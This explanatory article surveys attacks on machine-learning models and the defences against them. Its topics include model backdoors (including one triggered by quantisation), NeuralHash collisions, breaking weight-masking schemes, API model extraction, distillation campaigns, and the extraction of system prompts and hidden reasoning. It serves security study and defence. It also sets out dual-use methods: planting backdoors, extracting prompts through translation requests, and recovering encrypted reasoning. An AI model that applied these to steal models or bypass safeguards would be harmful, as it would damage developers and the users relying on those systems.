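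TYPHON changes selected weights in a model but keeps its structure. It first builds an editable version of the model, then calculates the new weights without training. The altered model may perform worse in general, or it may respond to a trigger while still handling ordinary inputs well. Finding which weights to change is hard because a model has many of them and they affect one another.

Other attacks slow the phone down or drain its battery. Some chips save work by skipping zeros inside a network. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added poisoned examples to a model's training data so that the trained model produced fewer zeros. Its accuracy stayed the same, but it used more energy and took longer to run. The attack may have no effect on chips that do not skip zeros. An attacker who has the model's gradients could also search for individual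 inputs that waste energy in this way, although the experiment altered the model instead.

These attacks harm other people only if those people run the altered model. An attacker can repackage the app, which means unpacking it, changing it and persuading people to install the new version. Some researchers left the model unchanged and instead added code to the app that rotated pictures or changed their colours before the model received them. But an attacker who can get people to install a repackaged app could also add code that steals their passwords. Altering the model makes most sense when the attacker wants to stay hidden, since a security scanner that examines an app's code may ignore the model's weights.

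A developer might also ship the altered model unknowingly. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant in a full-precision model and becomes active when quantisation rounds the weights. A developer who downloaded such a model could test it, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by quantising the model for phones.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known child sexual abuse material before users uploaded them to iCloud. The phone would use a model called NeuralHash to turn each photograph into a hash, a string of 96 bits, and compare it with the hashes of known images. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should stay much the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas changing one pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash.

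Later that month, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that the model was already on iPhones. According to the announcement, quoted in *Apple's CSAM Photo Scanner Reverse Engineered, Algorithm Exists in iOS 14.3* (iClarified, 2021), Ygvar found it in iOS 14.3 under disguised names, converted it to ONNX and rebuilt the algorithm in Python. Anyone could now run it on an ordinary computer. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, relayed early tests in which the hash tolerated resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Within hours, Cory Cornelius had made a collision, two different pictures with the same hash, according to a report that Tsai (2021) quotes in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision*.

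Apple said that the extracted version was out of date and that the company would not use it, according to *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* (AppleInsider). In *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, the blog Educated Guesswork answered "Not much", because a collision was unsurprising and did not really change the situation. Schneier was more critical, arguing that Apple had thought about the cryptography but not about how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

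A single pair of pictures could not settle how easily an attacker might make more. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the model from a Mac and measured this. NeuralHash scales a picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it through a network with 1.8 million weights, which produces 128 numbers. It multiplies these by a fixed matrix to get 96 scores, *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>96</sub>. The sign of each score determines one bit of the hash, so an attacker who wants a particular hash only has to give all 96 scores the right signs. The researchers did this by using gradients to reduce

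*L* = (1/96) Σ max(0, −*t*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is +1 if the target hash has a 1 in position *i*, and −1 if it has a 0. A score with the right sign contributes nothing to *L*, so each step works only on the bits that are still wrong. A second term in the calculation kept the picture close to the original.

Struppek and colleagues used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of Apple's database. They then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each one had the nearest hash in that set. They succeeded with 90.81% of them, after an average of 1,190 steps. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were often hard to see but sometimes conspicuous. Aiming for the nearest of 20,580 hashes is presumably easier than matching one hash chosen in advance, but an attacker who only wants to cause false alarms can also aim for the nearest.

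An attacker could flood Apple's reviewers with harmless pictures altered to match its database of illegal images, or try to incriminate someone by sending them such a picture. The attacker would first need hashes from the real database, which Apple planned to put on phones only in encrypted form. Struppek and colleagues say that anyone who already had some of the illegal images could calculate their hashes. Hiding an illegal image is easier, because any sufficiently different hash will do. The researchers report that small gradient-based changes, and even standard image edits, could prevent a match.

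### Who controls the input?

In their survey, Huang and colleagues object that adversarial examples are hard to use against real users. People normally take their own photographs, so an attacker must either interfere with those photographs or repackage the app. They consider both impractical and detectable once the app is on people's phones. The survey's first author, Yujin Huang, has made these attacks work, as a co-author of *Smart App Attack*.

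The objection is convincing for the skin-cancer app. Patients photograph their own skin, so a stranger would need control of a patient's phone to change the pixels, and could then simply change the diagnosis on the screen instead. The 47 successes out of 50 show that the model is fragile, but this fragility does not put patients at much risk from strangers.

An attacker can sometimes alter the scene in front of the camera instead, without access to the phone. Wu and colleagues found that paper tape on a road could make a navigation app miss a lane or misidentify it. A special printed background on a receipt cut another app's confidence that the image showed a receipt from 0.99 to about 0.10. A patterned tablecloth made a third app identify a knife as a hot dog. The researchers designed that pattern using pictures with a cut-out knife pasted onto it, so a real tablecloth might work less well.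 Three examples are too few to show how often such attacks would work.

The survey's objection fails when the attacker supplies the input. For example, Google Messages uses a filter that checks incoming pictures for nudity on the recipient's phone. The sender chooses the picture, and if both phones have the same model, the sender can use their own copy to adjust the picture until it passes, without access to the recipient's phone. NeuralHash was similar, since the users it was meant to catch would have chosen which pictures to upload.

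If a bank's face check relies on the phone to report a match, a fraudster who can fake that report has no need for an adversarial example. The copied model becomes useful if the bank instead has the phone upload the picture and runs the same model on the server. The fraudster cannot alter the server, but can use the copy to prepare a picture that the server's model will accept. The published tests give little evidence of how well this would work, because the nine models that Zhou and colleagues attacked classify things such as fruit, birds and plant diseases, and only one of Wu and colleagues' 100 models compares faces.

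Fraud checks on payments limit the attacker in another way, because the customer controls only some of the inputs. Suppose the linear model from the start of this section scores payments, and a fraudster can change 10 of its 1,000 inputs, such as the amount and the time of day. Changing each of the 10 by 0.1 moves the score by about 0.02, compared with 2.0 for changing all 1,000. The fraudster can make much larger changes, because the altered payment does not have to resemble the original, but cannot rewrite the account's history. A fraud model is therefore harder to fool if it relies mainly on facts that the customer cannot set.

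## Can a model be protected on a device the attacker owns?

A phone must carry out a model's real calculation to give correct answers, however well the developer hides the model. Huang and colleagues see this as the basic limit on disguising a model in software, because the hidden pieces must be reassembled when the app runs. A developer can make the calculation hard to follow, or move some or all of it into hardware that the phone's owner cannot inspect. A watermark may help the developer prove theft later, but it does not prevent it.

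### Disguised model files

*ModelObfuscator* (2023) describes a tool that rewrites LiteRT models to stop attackers from reading them. The tool renames layers, hides weights, disguises the structure, and adds shortcuts and extra layers. It then compiles a modified LiteRT library that can run the rewritten model, and the developer ships both in the app.

Huang and colleagues report that this increases running time by about 1%, memory use by about 20%, and the app's size by 3.2 to 59.8 MB. The extra size could put off developers of small models. The iOS models that Hu and colleagues collected averaged 0.45 MB, and the smallest increase is about seven times that.

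An attacker can still recover the weights by inserting code into the running app, according to the paper on DynaMO, a later tool. DynaMO changes the weights of randomly chosen operations and couples the operations in pairs that give correct results only when run together. This reduced weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52%, which is still a serious leak, and increased memory use by 28.1%.

Neither tool is designed to stop an attacker who uses the model without reading it. DeMistify does this by calling the app's own functions, and it worked on most apps with custom model formats. It should be able to treat an obfuscated model with its own library as another custom format. Ren and colleagues' test doesn't show whether it can, because they collected their apps before ModelObfuscator appeared.

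### Models tied to one app

MMGuard, another tool in Huang and colleagues' survey, is designed to make a stolen model useless outside its original app. It generates a key from information about the app's signature and its owner, then rewrites the model so that selected layers need this key to recover their correct weights. If a thief moves the model to another app, the generated key is wrong and the model gives poor answers. MMGuard also checks the model file when the app starts and blocks any model that someone has altered.

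The protection added an average of 449 milliseconds to the time an app needs to prepare its model, an increase of between 50% and 69%. The tool worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps, and most of the failures involved models or operations it did not support.

MMGuard generates the key, checks the file and recovers the weights on the phone, where an attacker can study or change the code that does so. Huang and colleagues argue this from the design and do not describe a specific attack. An attacker who leaves the app intact may not need to break MMGuard, because the genuine app always has the right key. MMGuard should therefore protect better against a rival who wants to reuse the model than against a fraudster who wants to experiment with it.

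### The whole model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor. The rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read its memory. Many phones have one called TrustZone, made by the chip designer Arm. If the model runs entirely inside the TEE, an owner who has taken control of Android still cannot copy the decrypted weights from memory.

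Phone makers set up TrustZone for small jobs such as storing keys, and protecting an LLM with it is hard for two reasons. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions of memory, so making room for an 8 GB model means moving other programs' data. The neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up a model's arithmetic, is also normally outside TrustZone's protection.

*TZ-LLM* reports that starting Llama-3-8B in the TEE took 11.6 seconds on a development board with 16 GB of memory. This included up to 4.2 seconds to make room in memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. Without the NPU, the processor then needed 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt.

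The proposed system shortens both waits. An LLM uses its weights in a predictable order, so the system can load and decrypt the later ones while it calculates with the earlier ones. It also puts a small NPU driver of about 1,000 lines in the TEE, and leaves the other 60,000 or so lines of driver code outside. The researchers compared it with three alternatives, using four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights:

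| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed after that |
|---|---|---|
| A TEE without these improvements | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| No protection, with weights loaded for each request | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| No protection, with weights already in memory | 8.1% to 21.2% longer on two benchmarks; an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on a third, which had short prompts | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

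The last row matters most for a chat app, where people often type short questions. The phone can reduce the wait by keeping some weights in the TEE between requests, but this leaves less memory for other apps.

*FlexServe* does not need an unbroken region of memory, because a small trusted monitor hides individual pages from the operating system wherever they are. Setting aside 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for one unbroken region. *TZ-LLM* rejected page hiding, partly because it slowed other apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst. *FlexServe* reports a similar average slowdown, 2.46%, but turns page hiding off when no protected model is running.

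On average, FlexServe produced its first token 2.44 times as fast as a TrustZone system with an NPU and overlapped loading. The researchers built that comparison system themselves, so the result is not a direct comparison with TZ-LLM. The speed advantage disappeared when the board had plenty of free memory.

Both papers exclude physical attacks and side channels such as timing. This is reasonable when the threat is malware on someone else's phone, but here the attacker owns the phone and can take it apart. *TZ-LLM* notes that TrustZone does not require encrypted memory, which leaves the weights open to attacks on the memory chips, and suggests that future hardware could fix this. Such attacks take much more skill than running Frida, so a TEE still greatly reduces the number of people who can steal the model.

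A TEE also doesn't stop the owner from using the model through the app, much as Pastuszak did with Apple's encrypted models. The app handles the input and the answer outside the TEE, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change either. *FlexServe* partly addresses this by signing a record of each request and answer, which a remote computer can check. A similar signature on the bank's face check would stop a fraudster from inventing a "match", but it would not prove that the picture came from the camera.

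Most app developers could not adopt either system today. Both are prototypes on development boards, and the phone's manufacturer has to sign the software that FlexServe runs in the TEE, so a bank could not install it on its own. *THEMIS* names limited adoption and the difficulty of supporting other companies' models as the main obstacles to using TEEs on phones.

### Splitting the work

Most of an LLM's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A layer with weights *W* receives an input *X* and computes *XW*. Several research groups have proposed leaving this multiplication to the phone's fast but unprotected graphics processor, and keeping only the lighter operations in the TEE. The TEE first disguises the weights with a secret mask and releases the result, O(*W*). The graphics processor returns *X* · O(*W*), and the TEE applies a recovery step R that removes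 the effect of the mask:

R(*X* · O(*W*)) = *XW*

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why the choice of mask is difficult. (They are a different group from the one that built REOM.) The TEE could add a random number to every weight, which would hide them very well. To recover the answer, however, it would have to multiply *X* by all those random numbers, which takes as much work as computing *XW* itself. A useful mask must be cheap to remove, so it needs a simple structure. The seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues analyzed use four kinds:

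| Mask | What the graphics processor receives | How the TEE recovers *XW* |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | *W* with its columns shuffled | Puts the columns of the result back in order |
| Scaling | *W* with each column multiplied by its own secret number | Divides each column of the result by that number |
| Sparse | *W* + *S*, where nearly every entry of *S* is zero | Subtracts *XS* |
| Low-rank | *W* + *AB*<sup>T</sup>, where *A* and *B* have only a few columns each | Subtracts (*XA*)*B*<sup>T</sup> |

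In the last row, *B*<sup>T</sup> is *B* with its columns written as rows. The product *AB*<sup>T</sup> has the same dimensions as *W*, but each of its columns is a weighted sum of the few columns of *A*.

### Why shuffling and rescaling fail

Suppose a layer's secret weights form a 2-by-2 matrix with columns (3, 4) and (2, −1). The TEE multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them. The developer made this model by training a public one a little further, so the attacker can download a matrix with similar columns.

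| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | (3, 4) | (2, −1) |
| After scaling | (6, 8) | (6, −3) |
| After swapping, as released | (6, −3) | (6, 8) |
| Public base model | (2.8, 4.1) | (2.1, −0.9) |

The method gives the TEE the right answer. For the input (1, 1), the graphics processor returns 3 and 14. The TEE swaps them, then divides the first by 2 and the second by 3 to get 7 and 1, the same outputs the secret weights would give.

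But if each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling has changed only the arrows' lengths (a negative number would also flip an arrow), and swapping has changed only their order. The attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The released column (6, −3) scores 0.14 against the first public column and 0.998 against the second, so it must correspond to the second. The attacker then shrinks each released column to the length of its matching public column. This gives (2.98, 3.97) and (2.04, −1.02), which are very close to the secret weights. Real columns have hundreds of entries, which makes accidental matches much less likely.

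ArrowMatch, an attack published in 2025, uses this idea against schemes that shuffle or rescale columns. The same researchers proposed replacing these schemes with ArrowCloak, which combines shuffling and rescaling with a low-rank mask. For the mask, the TEE adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column of the weights, which changes each column's direction.

### The Collapse attack

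Zhou and colleagues then showed that adding this mask was not enough, because their attack, Collapse, works even against all four masks combined. A sparse mask alters so few entries that a column's direction barely changes. A low-rank mask can change every entry, but only in a few directions. If *A* has 2 columns and each column of weights has 768 entries, the original information remains in the other 766 independent directions.

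The attacker first collects several masked copies of the same weights. Schemes such as ArrowCloak and LoRO, which uses only a low-rank mask, produce these copies in normal operation because the TEE regularly changes the mask to limit how long attackers can study it. The attacker takes, say, 32 columns from each of two copies and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns contain. If both groups came from the same original columns and *A* has 2 columns, the count is 36, with 32 directions from the weights and 2 from each mask. The count is higher if the groups differ. By swapping columns and counting again, the attacker can work out which columns correspond.

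With four matched copies, an attacker can calculate the low-rank masks and subtract them. The attacker then compares the columns with the public model, as in the small example, and repairs the remaining errors with a little training. Changing the mask more often can therefore make the weights easier to steal.

Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE and can identify the public base model. The attacker also has a set of labelled examples, at most 1% the size of the original training data, which they can collect by querying the app. The attacker does not break into the TEE or measure side channels, although Zhou and colleagues list other attacks that use side channels to recover weights.

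The researchers tested Collapse on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, using ten combinations of model and task. The accuracies below are averages over the ten:

| Protection | Masks | Accuracy from the masked weights alone | Accuracy after Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 41.0% | 90.6% |
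| ArrowCloak | Permutation, scaling, low-rank | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four masks | All | 39.7% | 90.0% |

An attacker with the unmasked weights would reach 91.1%, and the masks lower that by about one percentage point. Training the public model on the same small set of examples, without any stolen weights, gives 62.5%.

Each test was run only once, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The tests' narrow scope is a better reason for caution. All the tasks were classification, so the results do not establish how well a stolen chatbot would write. The researchers also tested only how each scheme masks its weights, without any other safeguards it may have. The attack also requires a related public model to compare with the protected one. A company could prevent that comparison by training its model from scratch, but few app developers could afford to.

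Zhou and colleagues propose a replacement that blends each column with another and also mixes the rows, so that no released column keeps its original direction. Under Collapse, the average accuracy of the stolen models fell to 62.2%, about what the attacker could achieve without the masked weights. On one task with the smaller Qwen model, however, the attacker still reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 51.2% from the public model alone.

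The researchers do not claim that their scheme is secure in general. They tested it only against the original form of Collapse and leave designing an attack on the new masks to future work. That restraint seems right, because they report that the designers of earlier schemes declared those schemes secure after showing that a handful of obvious attacks failed.

Speed is also a problem, because splitting the work is only worthwhile if it is faster than running everything in the TEE. In Zhou and colleagues' prototype, ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds to process one of the 12 blocks in BERT-Base, a small language model, and the replacement took 903. The graphics processor accounted for only 6 of ArrowCloak's 923 milliseconds, and nearly all the rest went on moving data and removing masks. The prototype runs Python in the TEE, and a more careful version would presumably be faster. Some newer graphics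 processors have their own TEEs, which reduce the need for masks, but many ordinary devices still lack such processors.

### Proving theft with a watermark

Owners usually watermark a model by secretly altering it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contains a particular mark. The model otherwise works normally. If a rival's app makes the same mistake, its model is probably a copy. The owner only needs to send pictures to the suspect app, so this can work even if the thief has encrypted the stolen model.

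*THEMIS* describes a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to finished apps. The tool extracts the model, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates the new weights without training, and puts the model back. It succeeded on 327 of 403 Android apps (81%), meaning that the app kept running and responded to the mark as planned. The failures came from apps that resist repackaging and from encrypted models that the tool could not extract.

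The researchers compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones to decide when an owner may claim theft. They required the suspect model to give the chosen wrong answer on at least 40% of the marked pictures, a threshold that separated the two groups well.

How much accuracy a model loses to watermarking depends on how much the app store knows about the model. In laboratory tests with plenty of suitable pictures, the researchers' best method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they had no list of labels and had to make up their own data, it lowered accuracy by between 3.5 and 12.8 points. One of the real apps they watermarked under those conditions identifies skin cancer, where even a small loss of accuracy could harm patients.

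The watermark survived three attacks that tried to remove it by training a copy of the model. *THEMIS* does not test fine-tuning or pruning (deleting less important weights), on the grounds that a model on a phone can't be trained. But REOM can rebuild most such models in a form that supports training, so a thief could try to train the watermark away. *THEMIS* does not establish whether this would work.

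A watermark is also a backdoor in the owner's app. In one demonstration, the mark made a traffic-sign app misread a stop sign. Anyone who learned the mark could use it against the app's users, so a bank would have good reason to leave such a mark out of its face check.

### Keeping the model on a server

A developer can avoid these problems by keeping the model on a server, so the phone's owner never receives the weights. An attacker may still be able to imitate the model by sending it many queries.

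The user then loses the privacy, speed and offline use that a model on the phone can offer, and the developer has to pay for the computing.

Whether a phone or a server is faster depends on the model. A small image classifier on the phone can classify a picture before it could finish uploading over a slow connection. A large LLM may be slower on the phone, even without protection. On *FlexServe*'s test board, reading 8 GB of weights from storage took 3.3 seconds, and an unprotected model using the NPU took 1.9 seconds to process a 128-token prompt. A server that already has the model in memory doesn't need to load the weights, and it probably has much faster processors.

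Moving the face check to a server is a fairly easy decision for the bank. A payment needs a connection anyway, so the customer loses no offline use. The bank already holds the customer's photograph, although it would now receive a new one before each large payment and have to protect those too. The server would also compare the faces, so the bank would not have to trust a match result from a phone that a fraudster may control.

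A filter that checks private messages for nudity is different, because running it on a server would send the company the pictures that users most want to keep private. Its developer would do better to leave the model on the phone, accept that people will copy it, and avoid relying on its secrecy.

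## Can a model be copied through its interface alone?

A server can keep a model's weights private, but each answer it sends reveals a little about them. With enough answers, an attacker can calculate a simple model's weights exactly. Researchers have also calculated one layer of a commercial LLM. To copy more of an LLM, an attacker has to train an imitation on its answers. Several AI companies accuse their rivals of doing this on a very large scale.

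### Solving for the weights

Suppose the bank's server scores payments for fraud using only two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. It calculates *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*, then converts *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Statisticians call this logistic regression. An attacker who sees *p* can reverse the conversion, because *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Three queries are enough to find the three unknown numbers:

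| Input | Answer *p* | *z* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | *w*<sub>2</sub> = −2 |

A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and the constant *b*, so the attack takes *d* + 1 queries. The inputs can even be random, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out. (An API, or application programming interface, is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.)

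The researchers tried their attacks on Amazon and BigML, which trained models for customers and ran them on their own servers. They had trained the models they attacked themselves, in their own accounts. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

BigML used decision trees, which check an input's features in sequence and follow a different branch for each result. Each path through a tree tends to end in its own confidence value, so an attacker with no equations to solve can instead use that value to recognise the path, change one feature at a time, and see when the path changes. Copying the larger of two trees took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. At BigML's minimum charges, that many queries cost between about $0.40 and $20, depending on the customer's subscription.

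A service can make copying harder by returning only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". In the two-input example, an attacker could fix *x*<sub>2</sub> at 1 and search for the value of *x*<sub>1</sub> at which the label changes. If that value lies between 0 and 4, ten queries that each halve the range will place it within 0.004 of the true value, which is 2. Two such points determine the line between the labels. They don't show how quickly the probability rises on either side, but a copy that returns only labels can work without that information. Tramèr and colleagues built label-only attacks for several kinds of model, and their copies matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that use probabilities.

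### One layer of a large language model

LLMs are too complicated for these methods. They take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change an input value slightly and observe the effect, and they contain components that the known equations do not cover. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) therefore starts with the final layer instead of the first.

Just before an LLM chooses a token, it has reduced the whole prompt to a list of numbers. The length of this list, often a few thousand, is the model's width. The final layer multiplies the list by a matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. Because there are far more scores than numbers in the list, the scores cannot all vary independently.

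Imagine a model of width 2 with a vocabulary of three tokens. Its first two scores are simply its two internal numbers, and its third score is their sum:

| Prompt | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3 |
| B | 0, 4, 4 |
| C | 5, −1, 4 |

The attacker sees three scores per prompt, but the third always equals the sum of the other two. However many prompts the attacker tries, the scores contain only two independent directions, so the model's width must be 2. With Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the number of independent directions stopped rising at about 2,048, its true width. The Collapse attack on masked weights also relies on counting independent directions.

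An attacker can also learn most of the final layer from the same scores. In the small example, the attacker can find the plane that contains every answer, but not which two arrows in that plane the model uses to build its answers. Carlini and colleagues likewise recover the final layer only up to a mixing of its columns.

Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let callers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to make a word less likely. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five, alongside the token that was most likely without the bias. The attacker could then subtract the bias and compare each of the four with that token, which gave four scores per query.

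OpenAI allowed the researchers to try this on five of its models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct:

| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests, among other defences, refusing any request that both sets a bias and asks for probabilities, which raises the attack's cost about tenfold. An attacker can still recover the scores by adjusting a token's bias until that token becomes the most likely, but the best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing the bias setting altogether would be safer, but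 developers use it to restrict a model to certain answers. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of its uses and still prevent the attack.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Their result matters mostly because a seemingly harmless API setting exposed exact information that the model's owner meant to keep secret.

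### Training an imitation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The attacker sends the teacher many prompts, saves its answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce each token of those answers. The student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. The student learns the skills that the prompts exercise and may learn little else, so an attacker who wants a model that programs well sends programming tasks.

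The teacher model can also mark the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good attempts at a task, and the teacher's marks can serve as the reward. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller versions. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model without permission.

Many LLMs write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning and show only a summary, partly because the full text makes good training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how much difference hiding it makes. The researchers trained one student model on the teacher model's exact reasoning and another on what an ordinary user sees, using programming and defensive security tasks.

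After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Its advantage was less clear after some reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish report on the study, that student led only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less. Hiding the reasoning may therefore weaken an imitation, but a distiller can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

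### What the companies reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with those of other customers.

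| Report | Who was responsible, according to the company | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests in ten days |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot AI, at least in part | 16,000 extraction requests in two days |

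Google reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program returns with its next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The attackers copied blocks from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write out the contents. They did not have to break the encryption because the system could already read the blocks.

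Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers had found a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model copied it out in plain text. The attack stopped working after the companies responded to the researchers' report.

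The distillers' gains are much less certain. OpenAI counted attempts but did not say how many succeeded, or how many of the roughly 4,000 users behind them had links to Moonshot. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It published a description of this evidence but not the underlying logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

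American security agencies support the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence of how much distillation contributed to the finished models. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

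The American companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the same companies of training on others' work without permission. This is a reason to want independent confirmation of their figures, though the figures may still be accurate.

### System prompts and provider keys

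A system prompt reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's question, so the model can repeat it. An attacker might ask for it directly, or ask for a translation of everything before the question. A filter that blocks exact copies of the prompt would miss the translation. The model may have made the text up, but the attacker can ask again in several new conversations and see whether the wording stays the same.

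Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list tool descriptions, worked examples and security policies among the things a prompt can reveal. Suppose the bank's system prompt tells the assistant to refer transfers above £5,000 to a member of staff. A fraudster who learns this will ask to transfer £4,999. The bank can keep the exact limit out of the prompt and have the transfer service apply it. The limit then also holds if a fraudster persuades the assistant to request a larger transfer.

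An app or web page that contacts an LLM's provider directly may also expose the developer's billing key. An attacker who does not find the key in the app's files can read it from the network traffic. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the attacker controls the device at one end. Requests sent with the stolen key also bypass the app's system prompt and limits.

Ibrahim and colleagues gained unrestricted access to a model in 120 Android apps, but that count covers every route to access, so the number of apps with an exposed key could be much smaller. The usual remedy is to keep the key on the developer's server and have the app send its requests there. The server can then identify the user, add the system prompt and enforce limits before it contacts the provider. A developer who has already shipped a key must cancel it, which will break installed copies of the app until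 users update.

### What slows an attacker down

A limit of 100 queries a day would lengthen the attack on Amazon's digit model from 70 seconds to a week. It would slow final-layer extraction far more, since that attack took up to 2 million queries just to find the width of OpenAI's smallest model. But these delays assume that the attacker uses a single account. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and OpenAI's two-day peak came to about four requests per user, which is too few to stop with any limit that honest customers would accept.

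Carlini and colleagues considered the narrower step of limiting how many times anyone may set biases for the same prompt. To enforce this limit against someone with many accounts, the provider would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which is bad for privacy.

Query limits are much easier to justify for a model with one narrow job. Few bank customers need more than a handful of face checks a day, so the bank can lock an account after several failures without annoying many people. By contrast, a company that uses an LLM to write software may legitimately send thousands of requests an hour.

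Giving less detailed answers also protects narrow models better than it protects LLMs. The bank can return "match" or "no match" and keep the score on its server, where its own staff can still use it to pick out borderline cases. Outside developers who buy access to a model are hurt more by losing the score, since they may need it to decide which cases a person should review. An LLM's provider can withhold token probabilities but still has to supply the answers a distiller wants.

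Providers have therefore concentrated on hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards. For reasoning in the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If each attempt has the same chance of success, an attacker now needs about 110 attempts for each piece of current reasoning instead of about four. This is a serious obstacle to collecting millions of examples, but a much smaller one to collecting a few.

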